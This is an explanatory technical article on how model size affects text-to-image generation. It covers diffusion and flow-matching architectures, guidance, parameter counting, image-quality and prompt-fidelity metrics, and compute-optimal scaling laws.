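# Model size in text-to-image generation: image quality, prompt fidelity and social bias

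## How text-to-image models work and what makes one larger

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers build these models from neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. They set the parameters by training the networks on large collections of captioned images. Published models have from tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters. More parameters might make pictures more realistic (image quality) or help them show more of what the prompt states (prompt fidelity). They might also change how the pictures portray people of different sexes, ages and skin colours, which is harder to test. Any answer about these effects depends on which parameters are counted, because a text-to-image model combines several networks and the advertised number usually covers only one of them.

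### From prompt to picture

Most current models follow a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder, now often a language model first trained for other purposes, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoiser uses those numbers to turn random noise into a latent, a compressed version of the image, over a few dozen steps. A decoder then expands the latent into pixels.

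The latent comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture and a decoder restores it. In Qwen-Image, an open model that its developers describe in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), each block of 8 by 8 pixels holds 192 colour values and the encoder replaces them with 16 numbers. The saving matters because the denoiser runs again and again. Most of the data in a digital picture encodes detail that the eye barely registers, as Rombach and colleagues pointed out, and a denoiser that works on raw pixels has to process all of it at every step. The decoder runs once. (A few recent models do without the latent: *PixelMoE* (2026) describes one that denoises pixels directly.)

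Training prepares the denoiser to remove noise of any strength. The procedure takes the latent z of a training image and an equally large grid n of random noise, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = t·z + (1 − t)·n

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean latent. The denoiser receives x_t, t and the encoded caption, and predicts the velocity z − n, the direction from the noise to the image. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of this prediction. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, moves a short way along the predicted velocity and repeats. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 50 such steps in *ABRA*. A single long step would give a blur because, when the input is pure noise, the prediction with the smallest squared error points to an average of all the images that might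 fit the caption. The prediction narrows to one picture only as structure appears in the latent.

This recipe is called flow matching. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in a similar way but train the network to predict the noise n. The difference matters little, because the mixing formula gives z − n = (x_t − n)/t, so the velocity can be computed from x_t and an estimate of n. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the two as different ways to get the same velocity field, which carries noise to data.

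Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net as their denoiser. A U-Net consists mainly of convolutions, filters that combine neighbouring positions. It shrinks the grid to work on coarse structure, then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which gives each position in the image its own weighted mix of the text encoder's output. Newer models mostly use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The transformer cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks in which every image token can use information from every other. In ABRA, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 image tokens. Qwen-Image puts the text and image tokens into one sequence.

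### Guidance

A denoiser that simply follows its training often matches the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, the invention of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers delete the caption from a fraction of the examples (one in ten for ABRA), so that a single network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions:

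v = v_uncond + w(v_cond − v_uncond)

With the guidance scale w at 0, the prompt has no effect, and w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the sampler moves the prediction further in the direction the prompt shifts it. Each step then requires two runs of the denoiser.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on models that take a category label, such as a breed of dog, instead of a prompt. At 128 by 128 pixels, raising w from 1 to 1.3 cut the FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, from 7.27 to 2.43. At w = 5, the FID was 21.53. (Their w is one less than the w used here.) Between w = 1 and w = 5, the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier can label with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. Strongly guided images were individually cleaner but less varied as a set, and their colours were oddly saturated. Song and Lai (2025), in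 *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, describe the same oversaturation in several versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models.

Guidance also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Chickering and colleagues searched for the best value of w separately for each model and metric, and found that it falls as models grow and as they train for longer. Using the same w for every model may therefore favor some sizes over others.

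### Autoregressive generators

Some image generators work more like language models. An encoder turns each training picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer learns to predict each code from the prompt and the codes before it. A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The model does not start from noise or go back over the whole image to refine it. Rombach and colleagues objected that such a sequence forces an arbitrary order on a two-dimensional picture, and that keeping it short enough requires heavy compression.

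Some models are hybrids. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 predicts text token by token but produces image tokens by diffusion, in a single network that began as a language model. Its parameter count therefore includes the part that processes the prompt, which the count for a separate denoiser leaves out.

### What "larger" can mean

Qwen-Image is described as a 20-billion-parameter model, but that figure counts only the denoiser. Its text encoder, the language model Qwen2.5-VL, has another 7 billion parameters, and the autoencoder has 54 million in its encoder and 73 million in its decoder, so the whole system has about 27 billion. Quoting the denoiser's size makes sense because, with 50 steps and guidance, the denoiser runs 100 times per picture, while the other parts run once or twice. From here on, "model size" means the denoiser's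 parameter count unless the text says otherwise.

The relative sizes of the denoiser and text encoder vary widely. The denoiser is several times larger than the text encoder in the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), but smaller in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). The imbalance is greatest in small models that researchers train for experiments, such as ABRA and the models in *Bigger is not Always Better* (Mei, Tu and colleagues, 2024).

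| Model | Denoiser | Text encoder (nominal size) | Encoder parameters per denoiser parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 20B | 7B | 0.35 |
| Ovis-Image | 7.37B | 2B | 0.27 |
| MOSS-Image | 5B | 9B | 1.8 |
| ABRA, largest | 1.97B | 4B | 2 |
| ABRA, smallest | 0.06B | 4B | 67 |
| Mei and colleagues, largest | 5B | 1.4B | 0.28 |
| Mei and colleagues, smallest | 0.039B | 1.4B | 36 |

Which parameters are counted makes a large difference in the last two rows. The denoiser grows roughly 130-fold between them, but the whole system grows only about fourfold because it also includes the text encoder and the 250-million-parameter autoencoder, which are the same for every model in the family.

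A denoiser can gain parameters by becoming deeper (more layers) or wider (more numbers per position in each layer), so two denoisers of equal size can have quite different shapes. The parameter count rises in proportion to depth but roughly with the square of width. Mei and colleagues changed only the width of their U-Net, from 64 base channels to 768, which raised the parameter count from 39 million to 5 billion. The ABRA models increase in both depth, from 19 blocks to 33, and width, from 384 to 1,792.

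People also call a model large because it was trained on many images. The number of training images can mean either the number of distinct images or the number processed, counting repeats. The largest ABRA model drew on a pool of 100 million samples and processed 770 million images, so it went through the pool almost eight times. Chickering and colleagues measure the amount of data in image tokens per parameter, which is the number of image patches seen in training divided by the denoiser's parameter count. The ratio for this model is about 400.

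Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, the largest ABRA model took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the smallest about 9 × 10¹⁸, a roughly thousandfold difference, because the largest had about 33 times the parameters and 33 times the data. Changing parameters, data or compute therefore means changing at least one of the other two. Mei and colleagues trained every model for the same 500,000 steps, so their 5-billion-parameter model used about 160 times the compute of the smallest. If they had equalised compute instead, the 5-billion-parameter model would have seen about 1/160 as many images as the smallest.

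A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. It replaces a layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. HunyuanImage 3.0 has 64 experts and uses 8 per token plus a shared one, so about 13 billion of its more than 80 billion parameters are active at a time. All of the parameters must be held in memory, but the amount of computation per token is closer to that of an ordinary 13-billion-parameter network. HunyuanImage 3.0 is four times as large as Qwen-Image's denoiser by total parameters, but about a third smaller by active parameters. Text encoders can have the same structure. The one in *Lens* (2026) has 20 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

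Even a claim that two models have equal active parameters needs checking. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes models that gain experts while their active expert parameters match those of an ordinary network. But the router grows with every expert added, and at 1,024 experts it raised the active parameter count by as much as 43% in one group of small models.

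### Controlled families and released models

To isolate the effect of size, researchers train a controlled family of models that differ only in size. All the ABRA models share the same dataset, autoencoder, frozen text encoder and training objective, and none received further tuning. If a larger one makes better pictures, the captions or the text encoder cannot be the reason. The developers also used a method for carrying the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) from small models to large ones, so that the effect of a poorly chosen rate would not be mistaken for an effect of size.

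These comparisons do not fully control for other differences between models. ABRA's larger models processed more images over a full run, so a fair comparison matches models on compute or tokens per parameter rather than simply using the end of training. Mei and colleagues kept the number of images equal but used one learning rate for every size, which may suit some sizes better than others. The largest models in the two families have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest released models. Most products are also tuned after the main training, which could change the pattern.

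Released models reach far greater sizes, but comparing them gives much weaker evidence about the effect of size. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the new model did substantially better than Qwen-Image in human evaluations. Between the two versions, the developers replaced the text encoder, built an autoencoder that compresses each side of the image 16-fold instead of 8-fold, reworked the captions, revised the tuning on human preferences and added a network that rewrites prompts. Comparing the finished models cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement, let alone isolate the effect of size.

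Data and captions differ at least as much between developers. Tencent's team began with more than 10 billion images and kept less than 45%, screening for sharpness and visual appeal among other things. The MOSS-Image team removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures but kept blurry and watermarked ones, and mentioned the flaws in the captions. When an image had both an original web caption and machine-written ones, the team used the original a fifth of the time in training. Qwen-Image's developers also kept some web captions, partly because these name plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model fails to recognise.

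Tuning after the main training can change a model's scores without changing its size. *E-MMDiT* (2025) reports scores for a 304-million-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, in which the model generates groups of images and is trained to favour those that a scoring system rates above their group's average. Its score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects, counts, colours and positions named in the prompt. Lumina-Image 2.0, with 2.6 billion parameters, scores 0.73 in the same comparison. On DPG, which uses longer and denser prompts, the small model rose only from 81.6 to 82.0, well below Lumina's 87.2, so how much tuning can make up for smaller size depends on the test.

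Distillation is another change that usually does not affect the parameter count. Developers train a student network to reproduce a slower teacher network's results in fewer steps. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a distilled version that needs 4 steps instead of the full model's 40.

In prompt rewriting, a language model expands or rewords the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The rewriter in Qwen-Image-2.0 started as a 9-billion-parameter language model, while MOSS-Image uses OpenAI's GPT-6. Neither counts towards the size of the image model. A rewriter may turn "a doctor" into a paragraph that specifies the doctor's age, sex and clothing. Those details then come from the language model, regardless of the denoiser's size.

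## How image quality and prompt fidelity are measured

Image quality is how realistic and free of defects a picture is, regardless of the prompt. Prompt fidelity is how fully the picture shows what the prompt states. If someone asks for "a black dog and a brown cat" and gets a flawless photograph of a brown dog and a black cat, the quality is high but the fidelity is poor. A smeared picture with a five-legged dog could still have both colours right. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often produce visually impressive pictures with the wrong number of objects or the wrong colours.

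Raters can confuse image quality with prompt fidelity. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked raters about quality in a separate question, so that a badly formed dog would not lower the fidelity rating of a picture that matched its prompt.

Human ratings are expensive, so most comparisons of models rely on automatic metrics. Quality metrics usually compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, while fidelity metrics compare each image with its prompt.

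### Distances between sets of pictures

The most common quality metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It uses Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. For each picture, real or generated, Inception produces 2,048 numbers just before its final classification. These features place the picture as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. FID reduces the real points to a mean μ_r and a covariance matrix Σ_r, does the same for the generated points (μ_g and Σ_g), and computes the distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with those values:

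FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If there were only one feature, each covariance matrix would be a single variance, s², and the second term would be s1² + s2² − 2·s1·s2. The formula then becomes:

FID = (m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)²

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation. If real images have mean 0 and deviation 1, a model with mean 0 and deviation 0.5 scores 0.25, because its pictures are right on average but too alike. A model with mean 0.5 and deviation 1 also scores 0.25, because its pictures have the right variety but the wrong average. So does a model with mean 0 and deviation 1.5, whose pictures vary too much. As *CADMA* (2026) points out, a better FID therefore does not show whether a model's pictures became more realistic, more varied or both.

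FID also compares only the mean and covariance of the image features. Chen (2026, *What FID Hides*) adjusted 512 small images of random noise until those two statistics matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 fresh real photographs scored 58.6. The real photographs did so badly because 512 pictures are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with about four million entries. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking FID*) found that FID for Stable Diffusion did not settle until the sample exceeded 20,000 images. The error in small samples differs between models, so it can change their ranking.

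Two alternatives avoid the Gaussian assumption. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which adds the average similarity between pictures within the real set to the average similarity within the generated set, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the two sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero at any sample size. KID still uses Inception's features. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which makes the same kind of calculation with features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and so covers far more than 1,000 categories.

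Jayasumana and colleagues compared FID, KID and CMMD with human ratings. They tested Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture over repeated passes, against a version of it that stopped early. Both versions started from the same random seeds, so the pictures in each pair had the same content and raters could concentrate on quality. Raters preferred the full model for 92.5% of 1,633 prompts and the early-stopped version for 6.9%. Lower scores are better on all three metrics. FID and KID both ranked the early-stopped version higher, with FID scores of 18.42 for that version and 21.40 for the full model. CMMD ranked the full model higher, with scores of 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the early-stopped version. The team that proposed CMMD chose this test, which covers one pair of settings on one model, so it shows that FID can be badly wrong but not how often.

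*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported a broader test. More than 1,000 participants made 207,000 judgements of whether single pictures were real or generated. The pictures came from 41 models that generate faces, bedrooms or everyday objects without a text prompt. No existing metric correlated strongly with how often a model's pictures fooled people. Diffusion models fooled people most on three of the four datasets, yet FID often ranked them behind generative adversarial networks, an older design. Replacing Inception in FID with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without category labels, removed this discrepancy.

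A score computed with better features still depends on which real pictures are used as the reference. Text-to-image researchers mostly use COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, and compared the results with six reference sets. More steps generally raised ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences. FID improved against two collections of faces but worsened against COCO and two other varied collections. On COCO, FID followed recall (how much of the real variety the generated pictures cover) more closely than precision (how close they come to real pictures). KID and a DINOv2 version of FID depended on the reference set in the same way.

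Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, traced two thirds of the increase on COCO to a single direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. With more steps, the generated pictures became even simpler, and so less like COCO's busy photographs. A larger model could therefore make cleaner pictures and still get a worse COCO FID if its compositions were also simpler.

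Agreement between metrics is more convincing when they use unrelated features. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) describes a method that starts generation from retrieved images. The method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine comparisons but lost one of them on CMMD. The model in that comparison generates images in a space built from DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent check.

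### Scores for matching the prompt

None of these distances takes the prompt into account. CLIPScore does, by using CLIP to turn both the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and measuring the angle θ between them:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos θ, 0)

*CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the score for judging captions of existing images, and image-generation researchers adopted it for judging images generated from prompts. Its main weakness is word order and grammar. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP encodes "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" in much the same way. This does limited harm on short prompts about one or two objects. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) chose the best CLIPScore cut-off for each type of prompt and found that it matched human verdicts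 of right or wrong 80% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the more complex prompts of *GenAI-Bench* (2024), CLIPScore ordered pairs of pictures as human ratings did only 50.8% of the time.

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a replacement. It uses a model that answers questions about pictures, inserts the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the model processes the words and picture together, the score can reflect which animal is eating which. Kamath and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.4% for VQAScore, which means that a picture people judged correct had a 92.4% chance of scoring above one they judged incorrect. But a single probability does not show which part of the prompt failed, and irrelevant parts of the picture can affect it. In *DIMCIM*,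 Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) used VQAScore to check the material of a dining table in a living room. The room influenced the result, so they left the room out of the question.

GenEval tests prompt fidelity with 553 prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of a red car and a blue bench". An object detector outlines the objects in each picture and counts them. For colours, the program cuts out each object, replaces its background with grey and has CLIP choose among the colour names. It works out positions from the centres of the outlines. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right. In the original test, GenEval's verdicts matched human ones 83% of the time. Its advantage over CLIPScore was largest for counting, at 22 percentage points. The errors were easy to trace. Overlapping objects of the same type could merge into one, the background showing through a hole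 could change an object's apparent colour, and the detector handled clip art badly. GenEval also covers only 80 everyday objects and does not measure image quality.

DPG-Bench has about 1,000 long, descriptive prompts. A language model splits each prompt into questions about individual details, a question-answering model checks them against the picture, and the score reflects the share of details that pass. A picture with 19 of 20 details right can score about 95 even if the missing one ruins it for the user. TIFA, an earlier method that also splits prompts into questions, reached an AUROC of 91.6% in tests by Kamath and colleagues. Those tests used short prompts built from templates, so the figure may be too optimistic for DPG-Bench, where the questions must cover several sentences of free text.

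### Benchmarks that go out of date

A test that agrees well with human raters when it is released can stop agreeing with them as image models change. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images that eight models, released over about three years, produced for GenEval. The last column below gives the share of prompts in GenEval 2, their harder successor to GenEval, for which a rater found every detail correct.

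| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

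GenEval's automatic score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often report improvements of only two or three points on GenEval, so errors this large can change which model ranks higher. Bagel, for example, scores higher than Gemini automatically but more than five points lower with human raters. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large tie on the automatic score, while human raters put the larger model 1.8 points ahead. That difference is only about ten pictures, and the two models differ in more than size, but it shows how the automatic score could miss a small benefit of size.

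GenEval has also become too easy. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, human raters passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini. The system in *RAISE* (2026), which repeatedly revises its pictures, reached 0.94 even on the automatic score. In *EPIC* (2026), which describes another method for improving pictures during generation, GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. This review covered only failures, so it didn't measure how many bad pictures GenEval had passed.

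GenEval 2 is harder because each prompt combines three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations). The best human-rated result was 85.3% of elements correct but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If errors were independent at that rate, about 38% of prompts would be fully correct, so most of the gap comes from asking for several elements at once.

Kamath and colleagues also introduced a scoring method, Soft-TIFA. It uses one question per prompt element and combines the probabilities of the correct answers, usually with a geometric mean, so one clear failure pulls down the whole score. Its AUROC was 94.5%. Soft-TIFA ranked the models in largely the same order as human raters did, but its scores differed from theirs. Gemini scored 44.6, while raters found 31.0% of its pictures fully correct.

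Question-answering models go out of date too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen-VL. Each version's scores matched human judgments well for image models released before it, but progressively less well for those released after it. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less, possibly because simple questions about single elements are less sensitive to changes in how the pictures look.

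The procedure a judge model follows can matter as much as the choice of model. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested an automatic procedure in which Gemini 2.5 Flash must base its answers on evidence from the picture and fixed rules determine the score. Its pass-or-fail verdict matched that of a majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that needed such evidence, asking the model directly for the answer gave only 68.4% agreement. Difficult prompts remain a weak point. *UniGenBench++* (2025) classified 168 disagreements between Gemini and human raters, and 53% concerned how objects combine or relate to one another. The judge is therefore least reliable on the abilities where newer image models still differ most.

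An image model trained on a judge's scores may also learn that judge's errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore reports results from a second judge, built on a different model, that answers the same questions.

### Preference votes

In a blind preference vote, people see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the better one. Public websites called arenas collect these votes and use them to rank models. Voters can consider whatever they care about, including flaws that no metric tests for. But the result combines looks, realism and match with the prompt into one number, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, so a model can win with attractive pictures that ignore part of the prompt.

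How much voters agree depends on what differs between the pictures. In the Muse experiment, where only quality differed, agreement was almost perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). Arenas do not control the content of the pictures in this way. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that results also depend on the choice of prompts and the rating format.

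Several automatic scores, including ImageReward and PickScore, come from models trained to predict human preferences, and these scores measure prompt fidelity poorly. Lin and colleagues tested them on Winoground, a set of puzzles that each have two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order. A correct answer matches both pictures and both captions. ImageReward was correct on 12.8% of the puzzles and PickScore on 6.8%, compared with 85.5% for people and 16.7% expected from random guessing.

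It is less certain that voters reward a polished style for its own sake. In Lee and Kim's experiment, ImageReward scores rose as the pictures became simpler and more focused on one subject, which is consistent with a taste for uncluttered images. But the extra denoising steps also reduced numerical errors, which may explain the higher scores instead. Teotia and colleagues attribute the limited variety in recent models' output to optimisation for human preference, which would make sense if voters tend to like the same look. A direct test would show voters the same content in plain and polished versions. Developers can at least track style separately. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses four yes-or-no questions per picture to detect visual styles that the prompt did not request.

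### Comparing sizes at one guidance scale

All these measurements depend on the guidance scale. Raising it makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Chen found that a model that generates images from category labels produced images that were too varied at low guidance and too similar at high guidance. FID penalises both problems but does not distinguish between them.

A made-up example with the one-dimensional formula shows how a fixed guidance setting can reverse a comparison. Real images again have mean 0 and deviation 1. Without guidance, a small model has mean 0.1 and deviation 1.6, and a large model has mean 0 and deviation 1.2. Suppose guidance leaves the means unchanged and shrinks both deviations by 35%. The small model's deviation falls to 1.04, and its score is 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116. The large model's deviation falls to 0.78, and its score is 0.0484,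 about four times worse. With the best guidance for each model, the small one would score 0.01 and the large one 0.

The bias in this example is in the same direction as in the ABRA models, where the larger ones needed less guidance. Chickering and colleagues consider comparisons at one fixed guidance scale insufficient, but such comparisons are common. Teotia and colleagues, for example, generated the images for most of their analysis at a scale of 7.5, although they also checked other values.

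The best guidance scale differs between metrics as well as between models, so a model's best FID and best CLIPScore may come from two settings that a user cannot use at once. Plotting FID against CLIPScore over a range of scales avoids this problem. If the larger model has the lower FID at every level of CLIPScore, its advantage on these two metrics does not depend on the choice of scale.

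## Image quality when size, data and training compute are varied under control

A larger denoiser trained on the same images learns to remove noise more accurately. In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models at Adobe that differed only in width, from 20 million to 1.12 billion parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They scaled the learning rates to suit each size. At every base learning rate they tried, wider models had lower loss, measured as the average squared error of the denoiser's predictions. Adding layers instead of width also lowered the loss.

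That comparison favors the large models because each of their training steps uses more compute. The widest model used roughly 56 times the compute of the narrowest. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters and more training images, and a model can be too large for that budget.

### Scaling laws and compute-optimal models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The usual form has three terms:

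L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of image tokens seen in training. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it sees more data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 runs:

L = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

The models have a mixture-of-experts design, so N counts active parameters. The constant 0.126 makes up most of the loss at any realistic size. Part of the denoiser's target is unpredictable, because no network can recover the exact noise added during training from an almost clean latent.

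The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Under the rule C = 6ND, doubling the parameters (N) at a fixed budget (C) halves the data (D). The table applies the formula to a budget of 1.92 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Its last column gives the share of the budget that the best model size would have saved while reaching the same loss.

| Active parameters | Image tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Compute wasted |
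|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 640B | 1,280 | 0.1393 | 45% |
| 1B | 320B | 320 | 0.1383 | 14% |
| 2B | 160B | 80 | 0.1380 | about 0 |
| 4B | 80B | 20 | 0.1383 | 14% |
| 8B | 40B | 5 | 0.1393 | 46% |

Diffusion loss falls so slowly that ten times the compute, spent in the best way, lowers it by less than 3%. A difference of a few tenths of a percent can therefore correspond to a lot of compute, which is why the amount of wasted compute differs even though the losses are nearly identical.

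The formula also gives the best split for other budgets. At the optimum, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller lowers the size term as much as it raises the data term, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this means the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.516 with these numbers, and the best amount of data as C^0.484, so both grow roughly with the square root of compute.

### Two hundred image tokens per parameter

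The ABRA models give the fullest evidence on text-to-image training, because Chickering and colleagues at Luma AI measured image quality as well as loss and used between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs per run. They trained six sizes, from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, on captioned web images. Each model saw about 400 image tokens per parameter, so that the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall within the tested range. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so they could treat an intermediate checkpoint as the result of a shorter run. For each token-to-parameter ratio, they fitted a curve of loss against compute across the model sizes, then compared the curves at equal compute.

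At nearly every compute budget, the lowest loss came at about 200 image tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule for language models is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the image models needed about ten times as much data for their size. Most other ways of fitting the same data gave estimates between 183 and 202. Leaving out any one of the five larger models kept the estimate between 188 and 207. Including the 60-million-parameter model, which the team excluded as an outlier, gives 186. Accounting for noise in the loss measurements gives a wider range, from 180 to 270.

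For a 2-billion-parameter denoiser, 200 tokens per parameter comes to 400 billion image tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is 1,024 tokens, so the model has to process about 390 million images, counting repeats. The training compute is

C = 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs

The rule of six operations per parameter and image token is a little low for these models. The team's fitted equations for size and data imply about 8.8, which would put training compute at 7 × 10²¹ operations. The data-to-parameter ratio of 200 hardly changes with the compute budget, so a tenfold increase calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and as much data.

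Developers often train a model past its optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In the ABRA family, this overtraining did little harm. At 400 tokens per parameter, the loss was less than 0.5% above the lowest achievable with the same compute. Training the largest model in one collection of language models at twice its optimal ratio raised its loss by about 4%, nearly 20 times the ABRA figure.

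Chickering and colleagues call overtraining "nearly free", which understates the penalty. Along their own curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so a 0.5% penalty in loss takes some 40% more compute to offset, and a 0.2% penalty about 15% more. The comparison with language models is also loose, because the share of the loss that training can remove is different for the two. Still, 15% more training compute may be worthwhile for a model that is about 30% smaller.

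Undertraining raised the loss much more. When a model was too large for its compute budget and saw far fewer than 200 tokens per parameter, its loss rose steeply, so the team advises erring towards a smaller model and more data. The true steepness is unclear because the team measured loss on a running average of each model's parameters that spans roughly 10,000 steps. At 20 tokens per parameter, an ABRA model had trained for fewer than 10,000 steps, so the average may still have contained much of the untrained network. The formula of Ge and colleagues gives almost equal penalties for making a model too large or too small, as the table of losses shows, because its two exponents are so similar.

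The best ratio of data to parameters also depends on image resolution. The Luma team trained ABRA models of 120 to 500 million parameters at four resolutions, assuming that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

| Picture width and height (pixels) | Tokens per image | Best tokens per parameter | Images for a 500M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 165 | 322 million |
| 384 | 576 | 202 | 175 million |
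| 512 | 1,024 | 235 | 115 million |
| 768 | 2,304 | 247 | 54 million |

Training on larger images requires more tokens but fewer images, because each image supplies more tokens. Neighbouring patches of a large image resemble each other, which probably makes each token less informative. The estimate for 512 pixels is 235 here and 199 in the main experiment, so these numbers are approximate.

### Picture quality improves too, but the best size depends on the metric

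A lower loss does not guarantee better pictures, because the loss measures single denoising steps and each picture takes 50 of them. The ABRA team therefore generated 50,000 pictures for each FID measurement and 25,000 for each of the other metrics. All the metrics improved steadily with compute. KID, for example, fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.11, where C is compute, so it dropped by about half when compute increased a thousandfold.

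The best way to divide compute between parameters and training tokens depends on the metric. In the following table, KDD and DMMD are versions of KID and CMMD that use DINOv2 features. The last column shows how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes when compute rises tenfold.

| Metric | Network that supplies the features | Best tokens per parameter | Change with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
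| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | −13% |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | −26% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −11% |
| FID | Inception | 182 | +32% |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +32% |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −28% |

For the best FID or KID, data should grow faster than model size as training compute C increases, roughly as C^0.56 for data and C^0.44 for parameters. For the best CMMD, the exponents are almost exactly reversed, and for the best CLIPScore, parameters should also grow slightly faster than data. CMMD has the highest optimal ratio of data to parameters in the table, so at ABRA's budgets its optimum still has the smallest model and the most data, but that ratio falls as compute increases.

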